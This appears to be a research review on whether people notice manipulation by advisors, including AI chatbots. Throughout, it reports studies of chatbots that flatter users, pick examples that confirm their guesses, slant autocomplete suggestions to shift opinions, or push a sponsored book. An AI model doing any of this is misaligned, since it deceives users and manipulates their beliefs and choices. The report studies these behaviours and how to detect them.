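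| Say whether the assistant favoured a particular book, for a possible bonus and after learning that it represented a seller | Werner and colleagues, two novels | 61% | No neutral group |

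## Do people notice flattery, selective facts and slanted wording?

In the bookshop experiment, readers were especially likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot expressed reservations about all the other books. Those reservations could all have been true. An advisor can mislead people without lying, by choosing which facts to mention and how to phrase them.

### How true statements mislead

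As a doctoral student in the late 1980s, McCornack asked people what they would say in situations that had led others to lie. He expected to sort their answers into truths and lies, but the typical answer mixed the two. To explain these mixtures, he used the philosopher Paul Grice's argument that conversation depends on four assumptions about the speaker. An advisor who secretly violates any of these assumptions can mislead a listener who still relies on it.

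| What the listener assumes | How the hotel assistant could exploit it |
|---|---|
| Quantity: the speaker gives all the relevant information | It mentions Hotel A's garden but not its poor reviews |
| Quality: the speaker tells the truth | It says that Hotel A is cheaper, which is false |
| Relevance: the speaker answers the question | Asked about the price, it describes the breakfast |
| Clarity: the speaker is clear and direct | It calls a hotel 40 minutes from the centre "well connected" |

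Only the false price would fail a fact-check. Suppose Hotel A has five strengths and five weaknesses, and the assistant mentions four of these ten facts, all strengths. Every sentence is true, so checking them one by one wouldn't reveal that the weaknesses were left out. Four facts picked at random would all be strengths only about 2.4% of the time (5 of the 210 possible selections), so a traveller with the full list would have good reason to be suspicious, but would also have little need for the assistant.

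People also judge omissions less harshly than lies. When McCornack and Levine tested the theory, people found all four kinds of violation deceptive, but found false statements the most deceptive. In a later study in Hong Kong, people regarded false and irrelevant statements as deceptive, but not incomplete or unclear ones. A traveller who learned that the assistant had left out the reviews might therefore not consider this deception.

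Misleading remarks of this kind are probably much more common than lies. In a 1975 study, people recorded an important conversation and then classed 61.5% of their own remarks as less than completely honest, compared with the 7% reported as lies in the three-month diary study. The higher figure includes exaggerations, half-truths and evasive answers, and people probably have more to hide in important conversations.

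### How agreement creates false certainty

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user where an independent judgment would be more useful. A sycophantic chatbot can also choose facts that fit what the user already believes. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that such selection can mislead even a perfectly rational person.

They imagine someone who sees some initial data, d₀, forms a hypothesis and tells a chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and gives an example of how the world really works. A sycophantic chatbot gives an example that one would expect if the hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this and revises each hypothesis h in the usual way after seeing the new example, d₁:

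p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

The new belief in a hypothesis is proportional to the old belief multiplied by how well the hypothesis predicts the example. This calculation is right only if the chatbot did not choose the example to suit the user.

For example, suppose Maria sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to guess the rule behind them. She gives a 60% chance to "even numbers that go up by two" and a 40% chance to "any even numbers". She tells the chatbot her first guess, and it replies with 8-10-12. If one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two, this example is ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. Her belief in the narrow rule therefore rises to:

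(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.94

A second example of the same kind raises her confidence in her guess to more than 99%. But the chatbot would have shown her these sequences whichever rule was true, so she has learned nothing and her confidence should still be 60%. If the broad rule is true, an unbiased chatbot's first example would have had a 90% chance of refuting her guess.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that the average belief across many such users doesn't move. If 60% of users state the narrow rule and 40% the broad one, each group receives examples of its own rule, and the average belief in the narrow rule after one example is still 60%. Each user becomes more certain of their guess, but the group gets no closer to the truth. The users' only mistake is to treat the chatbot's examples as a fair sample, so this can happen even to people who aren't vain or fond of agreement.

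Batista and Griffiths tested this by giving 557 people three rounds to discover a rule, which was "even numbers". Everyone started with the sequence 2-4-6. In each round, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them the next sequence.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
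| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People with the ordinary chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, yet they became slightly more confident. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the other groups, but too few to explain the gap. Another version of the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. The ordinary chatbot's choice of examples therefore seems to have done at least as much harm as open flattery.

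The experiment didn't measure whether people noticed that the sequences followed their guesses. But anyone who noticed would have had little reason to become more confident, so most people probably missed the pattern or didn't see why it mattered. The puzzle was also abstract and had low stakes, and people may hold on to political or personal beliefs for other reasons.

### Do users notice sycophancy?

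In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 undergraduates improve two faulty machine-learning programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot tended to confirm the students' mistaken ideas, and the other to correct them. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, yet they rated the two about equally for helpfulness and reliability.

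In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 24 participants said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Another five mentioned something other than sycophancy, such as formatting or depth of explanation. The remaining seven described something close to sycophancy, such as a chatbot that only reinforced their ideas. In such a small sample, 7 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 49%.

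These students had an advantage over ordinary users, because they had just tried two chatbots and an interviewer was asking them to compare the two. But they had used each chatbot on a different program, so they could attribute a difference to the task or to themselves. One student blamed a poor result with the sycophantic chatbot on having asked uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because the questions weren't open-ended enough. These explanations are hard to rule out, because a sycophantic chatbot's answers do depend on how the user asks.

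Sycophancy is also hard to notice when people talk about their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real past conflict with a chatbot that either defended or criticised what they had done. People whose chatbot defended them felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to use it again.

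Some participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and such comments were about as common for the critical one. Neither chatbot was objective, because each had instructions to take a fixed view of the user's behaviour. The critical chatbot was instructed to treat that behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so the higher ratings for the sycophantic one may partly reflect a dislike of harsh criticism.

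An assistant that disagrees more politely still loses some approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of the same OpenAI model. One had instructions to put accuracy first while remaining respectful, two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

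Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss questions such as whether a four-day week should be standard, each with one of the four versions. People rated the accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average trust rating was 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. The ordinary version's ratings on these three measures did not differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version.

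If people had recognised strong sycophancy and considered it a fault, they should have trusted that version less. But they were discussing matters of opinion, so they had little chance to see it abandon a correct answer. Naveed and Fain caution that their results don't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers, and the accurate version's tone may also have put people off.

Some users notice sycophancy. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some users had become suspicious of stock praise, such as "Perfect" or "Fantastic" at the start of every answer. Others tested the chatbot with business ideas they knew to be bad, pretended to be somebody else, or put the same question to a rival chatbot.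 Some noticed that ChatGPT's position changed depending on how they framed the question.

All these methods except spotting stock praise involve comparing the answer with something outside it, much as people usually discover lies through outside evidence. They take effort, so users are unlikely to try them unless they are already suspicious. The forum posts can't show what share of users notice sycophancy, because people who haven't noticed it have no reason to post about it. In the hotel experiment, participants rarely flagged flattery even though they only had to press a button.

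### Are people who like agreement being deceived?

Someone who wants comfort after a bad day and knows the chatbot will take their side isn't misled. Noshin and colleagues found that people coping with trauma, poor mental health or isolation often sought affirmation deliberately. This suggests that some people want sycophancy and may notice it without complaining.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly about a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots. One was sycophantic, one was neutral and one challenged what they said. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.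 Many of them apparently wanted a good listener and knew they were choosing one.

The argument is much weaker when people want to know whether they are right. A user who asks "Was I wrong to say that?" learns something from a "no" only if the chatbot would sometimes say "yes". Cheng and colleagues gave 11 AI models 2,000 accounts of conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

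Suppose a model sides with 51% of people who are in the wrong and 90% of people who are in the right, and that a user is equally likely to be either. The model's approval should raise the user's confidence that they are right from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.51) = 64%. A user who wrongly believes that the model is objective, and would side with only 10% of people in the wrong, will be 90% confident instead.

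The students with faulty programs are an even clearer case, because they wanted working programs and agreement was no substitute. Most did not know that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other, so they could not have chosen to accept worse results in exchange for agreement.

To test the objection fairly, researchers would tell people how often a chatbot sides with users who are wrong, then let them choose. Ibrahim and colleagues did not label their chatbots, and Cheng and colleagues explained their chatbots' instructions only after people had rated the chatbots. Cheng and colleagues suspect that preferences may change once people can see the sycophancy, just as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

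But recognizing flattery may not stop it from working. According to The Transmitter, B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass found about 30 years ago that people responded to a computer's flattery even when they knew it was flattery. These people were not deceived, but the flattery may still have been manipulative, because manipulation can also work through a weakness in judgment.

### Slanted suggestions from a writing assistant

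An assistant that favours one side of an argument will agree with some users and disagree with others, so researchers can compare how often each group notices. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. For the rest, GPT-3, an early language model, suggested ways to continue their sentences. It had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad.

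Both the posts and the writers' opinions moved towards the assistant's side. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. On average, each assistant moved opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

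Laziness explains only part of the effect on the posts. People who finished quickly were affected most, but the slant also appeared in posts by people who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

Independent raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported its side, so the slant was not subtle. Yet only 10% of the people who already agreed with that side denied that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those who held the opposite view. People seem to notice a slant more readily when it goes against their own views, which may help explain why sycophancy so often goes unnoticed.

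But the extra 20 points may not reflect better detection. Some people might call any assistant unbalanced if it kept making points they disagreed with. No one in the experiment used an even-handed assistant, so the experiment didn't measure how often people would wrongly call one unbalanced. The question also combined balance with reasonableness, and a person could find the suggestions one-sided but reasonable.

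Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later ran two similar experiments with 2,582 people, using newer models and different topics. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that opinions in the first experiment, about standardised tests in education, moved nearly half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions. In the second experiment, the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could confirm that individuals had changed their minds.

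About three-quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. So at most about a quarter reported a slant, close to the 22.3% who reported bias in the persuasive bookshop chatbot.

In the first experiment, seeing the assistant's suggestions while typing changed people's opinions more than reading its arguments as a list before writing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers one explanation, that people who write with AI spend less time recalling their own ideas and more time evaluating and developing the AI's. Even writers who reject a suggestion have stopped to think about it. Williams-Ceci mentions another possibility, that people infer their opinions partly from what they have just written, but the experiments were not designed to distinguish between such explanations.

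In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the change in opinions, as Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

A different kind of warning may work better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change their minds. Some first read that its training data favoured the political party they opposed, and people who thought it biased were harder to persuade. Those who read this warning knew which way the bias ran and had a partisan reason to resist it. ChatGPT was also arguing with them openly, whereas the writing assistant suggested its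 arguments as endings to people's own sentences.

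## Do time pressure, expertise and stakes change detection?

Most people in these experiments could take their time, knew little about the subject and had little to lose. Outside the laboratory, a patient may have ten minutes to agree to an operation, and an experienced investor may be deciding about a whole pension. Time pressure, expertise and stakes could change people's sensitivity (d′), which is their ability to tell manipulation from honest advice, or only how readily they become suspicious. If hurry lowers a traveller's hit rate from 50% to 40% and the false-alarm rate from 40% to 31%, the traveller catches less manipulation, but d′ stays at about 0.25.

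### Belief under hurry and distraction

In the early 1990s, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues revived the philosopher Spinoza's idea that people believe a statement as they understand it and need extra effort to reject it. If so, busy people should accept more false statements. In a 1990 experiment, participants read invented definitions such as "A monishna is a star" and then learned whether each was true or false. On some trials, they also had to respond to a tone. The interruption cut the share of false statements that people later identified correctly from 55% to 35%, but barely changed the share for true statements.

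A 1993 experiment found the same pattern in decisions. Participants read crime reports in which text colour marked some statements as false, then recommended prison sentences. Those who had to search for digits as they read recommended about 11 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and about 6 when they made it seem milder. Undistracted readers recommended about 7 and 6 years, respectively.

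The researchers had told participants which statements were false, so these experiments measured how well people retain a correction rather than how well they detect a falsehood. Uri Hasson and colleagues found in 2005 that the effect disappeared when learning that a statement was false was itself informative, such as learning that somebody does not own a television. In 2009, Tobias Richter and colleagues found that people quickly rejected statements that contradicted what they already knew, even when distracted. Distraction therefore matters most when people have no knowledge to check a claim against, like a traveller who has never seen either hotel.

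Research on quick judgments of lies gives mixed results. In 2009, Jaume Masip and colleagues had observers judge the same statement at several points, and found that they were most inclined to believe the speaker at the beginning. Waiting made them better at recognising lies but worse at recognising truths, mainly because they became less inclined to believe the speaker. Also in 2009, Justin Albrechtsen and colleagues reported that students who saw 15-second clips distinguished true from false statements better than students who saw three minutes of the same interviews.

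Extra time seems more useful for written claims. In *Fake News, Fast and Slow* (2020), Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook had people rate news headlines under a deadline while remembering a pattern, then reconsider without either constraint. Reconsidering reduced belief in false headlines but barely affected belief in true ones, so people became better at telling the two apart. In a 2019 experiment by Helen Jones and colleagues, people who had to answer quickly also made more mistakes when sorting real emails from fraudulent ones.

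The difference probably arises because extra time helps only if people have something useful to do with it. Someone who watches a stranger for longer mostly collects more weak cues, while someone reading a headline can compare it with what they already know. Slanted hotel advice is more like the headline, because a suspicious traveller with ten spare minutes can look up the ratings.

### Deadlines and wrong advice from AI

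In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested experts rather than laypeople under time pressure. They asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then to estimate it again for the same images two weeks later with predictions from an AI system. Both times, the pathologists judged half of the images under time pressure.

Under time pressure, the pathologists' reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale much like the weight of advice. If a pathologist correctly estimated 40% and the AI wrongly predicted 60%, the final answer would be 49.6% with reliance of 0.48 and 50.8% with reliance of 0.54. The difference is small for a single image, but it always moves the answer towards the AI's.

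A wrong AI prediction overturned a pathologist's initially correct estimate about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI improved the pathologists' estimates overall and offset some of the harm from time pressure. Relying more on a tool that is usually right can be a sensible response to a deadline. On this evidence, time pressure made the experts rely more on AI advice in general, without making them noticeably worse at telling good predictions from bad.

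Even this increase in reliance doesn't appear in every experiment. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support in emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation. Time pressure may keep people from absorbing advice as well as from checking it.

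People who choose to take longer also seem to become more sceptical rather than more discerning. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who deliberated longer were more likely to keep their own correct answers when the AI was wrong, but also more likely to reject the AI when it was right. However, participants chose how long to deliberate, so they may have spent longer on the cases where they already doubted the AI.

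### Are some people good at spotting liars?

Working as a detective or judge seems to do little to improve a person's ability to tell when strangers are lying, even though people in these jobs listen to far more liars than most people do. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies with 16,537 participants and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people. Accuracy was also not significantly related to age, education, experience or confidence. One plausible reason is that the job provides poor feedback, since a detective who wrongly believes a liar may never find out.

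In a 2008 analysis of 247 samples, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people differ very little in their ability to detect lies. Some people in every experiment score 70% or 80%, but luck alone produces a wide spread. A judge with a 54% chance of being right about each of 16 messages will typically score within about 12 points of 54%, and will occasionally score far above it. After removing the spread that chance would produce, Bond and DePaulo estimated that people's ability had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. If so, nearly everyone's true ability lies within two points of the average.

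People differed more in how inclined they were to believe others, and more still in how honest they seemed when speaking, whether or not they were lying. Of all the individual differences in the analysis, the speaker's credibility had the greatest effect on whether they were believed. When someone chooses an advisor, their impression of the advisor's honesty therefore depends more on the advisor's manner than on their own judgment.

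The best-known challenge to this view comes from Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman, who reported in 2004 finding 29 "truth wizards" among more than 12,000 people tested. To qualify, a person had to score at least 90% on one test and then at least 80% on one or both of two others. Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied in 2007 that chance could explain the result.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose each test has ten items and everyone has a 54% chance of getting each one right. About 2% of people will score nine or ten on the first test, and about 17% of those will score at least eight on one of the others:

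12,000 × 0.020 × 0.17 ≈ 41

Luck could therefore produce more wizards than O'Sullivan and Ekman found. (Pure guessing at 50% accuracy would produce about 14.) But fewer people would have passed by luck if some who passed the first test never took the others, so the calculation doesn't prove that the wizards had no skill.

Retesting is a better way to tell skill from luck, because people who score well by luck seldom do so again. In 2008, Gary Bond tested 112 people who worked in law enforcement and 122 students. Eleven of the law enforcement workers scored at least 80%, and two of them still did very well in further tests. A few people may therefore be gifted at detection, but they are too rare for most people to have one to consult, and their own confidence doesn't help identify them.

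### Why skilled questioners do so much better

The people in all these studies watched the speaker without taking part. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes Timothy Levine's complaint that a real interrogator instead asks strategic questions to draw out the truth.

Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, tested how well expert interrogators could tell whether students had cheated in a trivia game. The students played for money with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers, and the experimenter left them alone with the answers. An expert then interviewed each student about what had happened. One expert conducted 33 interviews and was right every time. Five other experts conducted 89 interviews and were right in 97.8% of them.

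The experts seem to have succeeded largely because their questions got the students to say more revealing things. When 136 other students with no special training watched tapes of the first expert's interviews, they were right 79.1% of the time. ScienceBlog reports that viewers of the later interviews, who also had no special training, reached 93.6%. For unbiased judges, these scores correspond to d′ of about 1.6 and 3.0, compared with the usual 0.2.

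This fits Hartwig and Bond's conclusion that lie detection improves more when liars and truth-tellers behave more differently than when judges learn better cues. A good question widens the difference because an honest student can easily describe what happened while the experimenter was away, but a cheat has to invent something, leave something out or confess. Unlike the interviewers in many earlier experiments, the experts could press for confessions, which must account for some of their success.

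The choice of questions can also reduce accuracy. Levine, Blair and Clare (2014), in *Diagnostic Utility*, compared different sets of questions and found that accuracy ranged from 32% to 73%. For unbiased judges, that corresponds to a d′ of about −0.9 to 1.2. At 32%, a judge would do better by reversing every verdict, so people must have been interpreting real differences the wrong way round. In two of the experiments, certain questions pushed federal investigators' accuracy below chance, but not students'. Experience may have taught the investigators to see guilt in answers that honest people also give.

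Another effective method is to hold back evidence. Suppose a detective knows from a receipt that a suspect visited a shop, but first asks about the suspect's afternoon. An innocent person will probably mention the shop, while a guilty one may deny going there, contradicting the receipt. Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) gives 85% accuracy for this strategy, compared with up to 77% for expert questioning more generally.

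Clients can use the same method by asking an advisor a question they can already answer. A traveller who has read the poor reviews of Hotel A could ask what its guests complain about. If the assistant mentions only that breakfast ends early, the traveller has reason to suspect it is leaving out other complaints. This is a stronger test than asking whether the advice is fair, since an honest advisor and a slanted one would both say yes.

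The students in Levine's experiments were easier to catch than a professional advisor would be. They had just cheated, had little time to prepare a story and faced interviewers who knew exactly what they might have done. A broker has answered the usual questions many times. An AI assistant can also answer a question with more slanted facts, as the shopping assistant in the two-novel experiment did when a reader asked about the other book. Questioning an advisor helps most when the client already knows some of the answers.

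### How much does knowledge of the subject help?

Someone who knows the subject can judge the advice instead of the advisor. The clearest evidence comes from medical experiments in which an AI system gives wrong advice, by accident or by design. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

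| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The last column is a rough calculation that counts a correct answer after a wrong suggestion as a hit and an incorrect answer after a right suggestion as a false alarm. On this measure, the inexperienced radiologists were no more likely to depart from a wrong suggestion than from a right one. The very experienced group did much better. They also got slightly more answers right when the suggestion was right, so general distrust of the AI doesn't explain their result. The figures are probably too low for all three groups, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category.

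Expertise therefore improved sensitivity, but even the best group, who had years of training and could see the image for themselves, erred in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that pathologists relied less on the AI if they had more experience or had been more confident when working alone. Pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. An expert's confidence after reading advice may come partly from the advice, and is a poor sign that the expert has checked it.

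In a 2005 study by Stephan Dreiseitl and Michael Binder, less experienced physicians were also more likely to change a diagnosis to match a computer's suggestion. It is often reasonable for novices to rely more on advice, since they have more to learn from it, but it also means that the people who most need an advisor are the least able to catch a bad one. Mistakes are probably easier to catch than manipulation because nobody has designed them to look plausible. A slanted recommendation may be one that a competent advisor could honestly make, and then even an expert who sees only that recommendation can find nothing wrong with it.

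### When the deceiver has more to lose

In theory, lies should be easier to spot when the liar has more at stake, because fear or effort might show. The 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues partly supports this. Cues to lying were more pronounced when speakers were motivated to succeed, particularly when success affected their self-image rather than their income, and when they lied about something they had done wrong.

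A broker's commission is a financial motive, which is the weaker kind, and a broker who sees a sales pitch as normal business has no wrongdoing to hide. Many of the cues also come from the speaker's voice or face, which people reading an AI assistant's text can't hear or see.

Bond and DePaulo found that speakers who wanted to be believed seemed more deceptive, whether or not they were lying. An innocent suspect can be as tense as a guilty one. High stakes for the speaker may therefore lead observers to suspect more people without making them much better at identifying the liars.

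Police officers may be an exception. O'Sullivan and colleagues combined 23 studies in 2009 and found that officers were significantly more accurate when the liars had a lot to gain or lose. They argued that earlier experiments had underestimated the police by testing them on trivial lies. That is possible, but laypeople might also have done better with the same recordings, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the officers were skilled or the lies were easier to detect.

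### When the person taking advice has more to lose

Trying harder to detect lies, as people might when the stakes are higher, has not reliably helped in experiments. James Forrest and Robert Feldman reported in 2000 that judges who were more involved in the task were worse at detecting lies, and Stephen Porter and colleagues found in 2007 that highly motivated judges did worse than others. Effort may lead people to rely more on weak or misleading cues. In Clare's experiment, a larger personal stake did not even make students think noticeably more about honesty.

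Paying people for correct answers has a clearer effect on how they treat wrong AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments with 3,132 people, in which the AI's advice was always wrong. Access to the advice reduced the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9% (Constantin, 2026, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*). When correct answers earned money, people asked for advice much less often, overruled it more often and got more answers right, but they still said "I don't know" far less than people without AI did. Because the advice was never right, these experiments can't show whether payment improved people's judgment or made them distrust the advice in general.

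In *Raising the Stakes*, by contrast, participants with more at stake tended to defer more often to the AI when it was wrong, although the trend was uncertain. When a decision is important, some people may check the advice, and others may leave the decision to whoever seems more competent. Neither response is reliable enough in these results to predict what a particular user will do.

### Do people follow AI advice on serious matters?

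The largest study of advice on real decisions is a trial by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the company Limbic AI. The first version of *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,302 people in Britain who talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

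The researchers later enlarged the trial to 6,474 people and added two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. Yamashita (2026) reports in ITmedia News that 74.6% to 79.3% of people who discussed a personal matter followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the control group. More than 65% followed even high-stakes advice, meaning advice that had serious consequences, was hard to reverse or took a lot of time. For problems rated very severe, the figure was 64%, according to the Japanese website Pahoo (2026).

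These figures measure how often people follow advice, not how often they fail to detect bad advice. A separate program screened every reply and removed potentially harmful ones before participants saw them. Without it, Pahoo notes, 73 of the 6,474 participants would have seen at least one such reply. Nearly all the advice was therefore reasonable, and people who checked it carefully would often have followed it anyway. The trial suggests that people are not much more reluctant to act on a chatbot's advice when more is at stake, so their caution might not limit the damage if someone slanted that advice.

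In the first version of the trial, people were more likely to follow advice they had found surprising. Many of them seem to have seen it as a fresh idea, although in Levine's theory a statement that conflicts with what a listener knows can trigger doubt. The link is only a correlation, and the surprising suggestions may have been better than the others.

Reports of following advice may also exaggerate its influence. The control group's 55.4% is high for a chat about hobbies, and some people in both groups may have done what they already planned to do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) used real money instead of self-report. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and some didn't discuss it. Participants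 rated the AI advisor above the human one, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. Many may already have had firm views about charity, or the advisors may not have pushed them to give more or less.

### Age, trust and susceptibility to misinformation

In the British trial, younger people, religious people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the chatbot's advice. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that younger people also more often asked chatbots to settle subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. The study used 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, many of whom had not realised how often they asked such questions and were unhappy when they saw the results. Users who don't notice that they have handed over a decision are probably less likely to ask who benefits from it.

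Studies of false news distinguish more cleanly than most studies of advice between sensitivity (how well people tell true from false) and readiness to suspect. *Susceptibility to Online Misinformation* (Sultan et al., 2024) combined data from 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged headlines. People correctly classified 68.5% of the true headlines and 67.2% of the false ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.9. Older people and those who did better on tests of analytical thinking were more accurate and more inclined to call headlines false. People were more inclined to believe headlines that suited their politics or seemed familiar.

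Older people's better judgment does not always carry over into what they do. A study of Facebook users during the 2016 American election found that those over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from false-news sites as the youngest group. Here too, people can fail to resist what they are able to recognize, perhaps because they don't ask themselves whether an article is true when they share it. Skill at judging headlines may also be of limited use against a slanted choice of true facts, because readers can sometimes reject a headline's factual claims from general knowledge.

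Trust in AI also affects how much people rely on it. Cheng and colleagues identify people's perceptions of AI as one reason they hand over personal decisions, and the pathologists relied more on the AI when they felt confident working with it. Lower trust alone would make users less likely to accept both manipulative and helpful advice, so it would shift their criterion for accepting advice without improving their ability to tell the two apart.

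The table below sets out the effect of each condition and how good the evidence is.

| Condition | Effect on sensitivity | Effect on readiness to suspect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry or distraction | Lower for written claims that people could check; mixed for filmed lies | Often lower, but not always with AI advice | Moderate for headlines, mixed for AI advice |
| Professional experience of liars | Almost none when watching strangers | Varies more between people than ability does | Strong |
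| Skilled questioning | Much higher, though bad questions can push it below zero | Not clearly measured | Moderate; striking results, mostly from one group of researchers and student cheats |
| Knowledge of the subject | Higher, but experts still accept much wrong advice | Higher | Moderate; mostly small medical studies of errors |
| Higher stakes for the deceiver | Perhaps slightly higher | Higher towards liars and honest speakers alike | Moderate |
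| Higher stakes for the person taking advice | No consistent gain | Higher in some experiments, lower in others | Weak |
| Older age | Higher for headlines, no clear effect for lies | Higher for headlines | Strong for headlines, weak for slanted advice |
| Analytical thinking | Higher for headlines | Higher for headlines | Strong for headlines, weak for slanted advice |
| Trust in AI | No clear effect | Lower | Moderate for reliance, weak for detection |

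## Do warnings, disclosures and training help?

If people seldom notice a slant by themselves, others could help them. Advisors can disclose what they stand to gain, a separate program can warn users during a conversation, and a course can teach people beforehand what to look for. A useful measure improves discernment between good and bad advice, meaning sensitivity (d′). If a measure only shifts the criterion, it makes people more suspicious of all advice. A traveller who distrusts every hotel recommendation will avoid Hotel A but will also reject good recommendations.

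### When advisors disclose a conflict of interest

Disclosure is the usual response to conflicts of interest in finance and medicine, partly because it lets advisors carry on much as before. To benefit from it, clients must estimate how much the conflict has biased the advice and correct for that. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argue that clients usually correct too little, and that disclosure can also make the advice worse.

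Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes their experiment in detail. Some of the 147 students played clients, who guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others played advisors, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Clients always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisors did too, but the other two groups earned more when the client guessed too high. In one of those two groups, a note in large bold type under the advice told the client about this incentive.

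| Average per jar (true average $18.16) | Advisor paid for accuracy | Advisor paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Advisor paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

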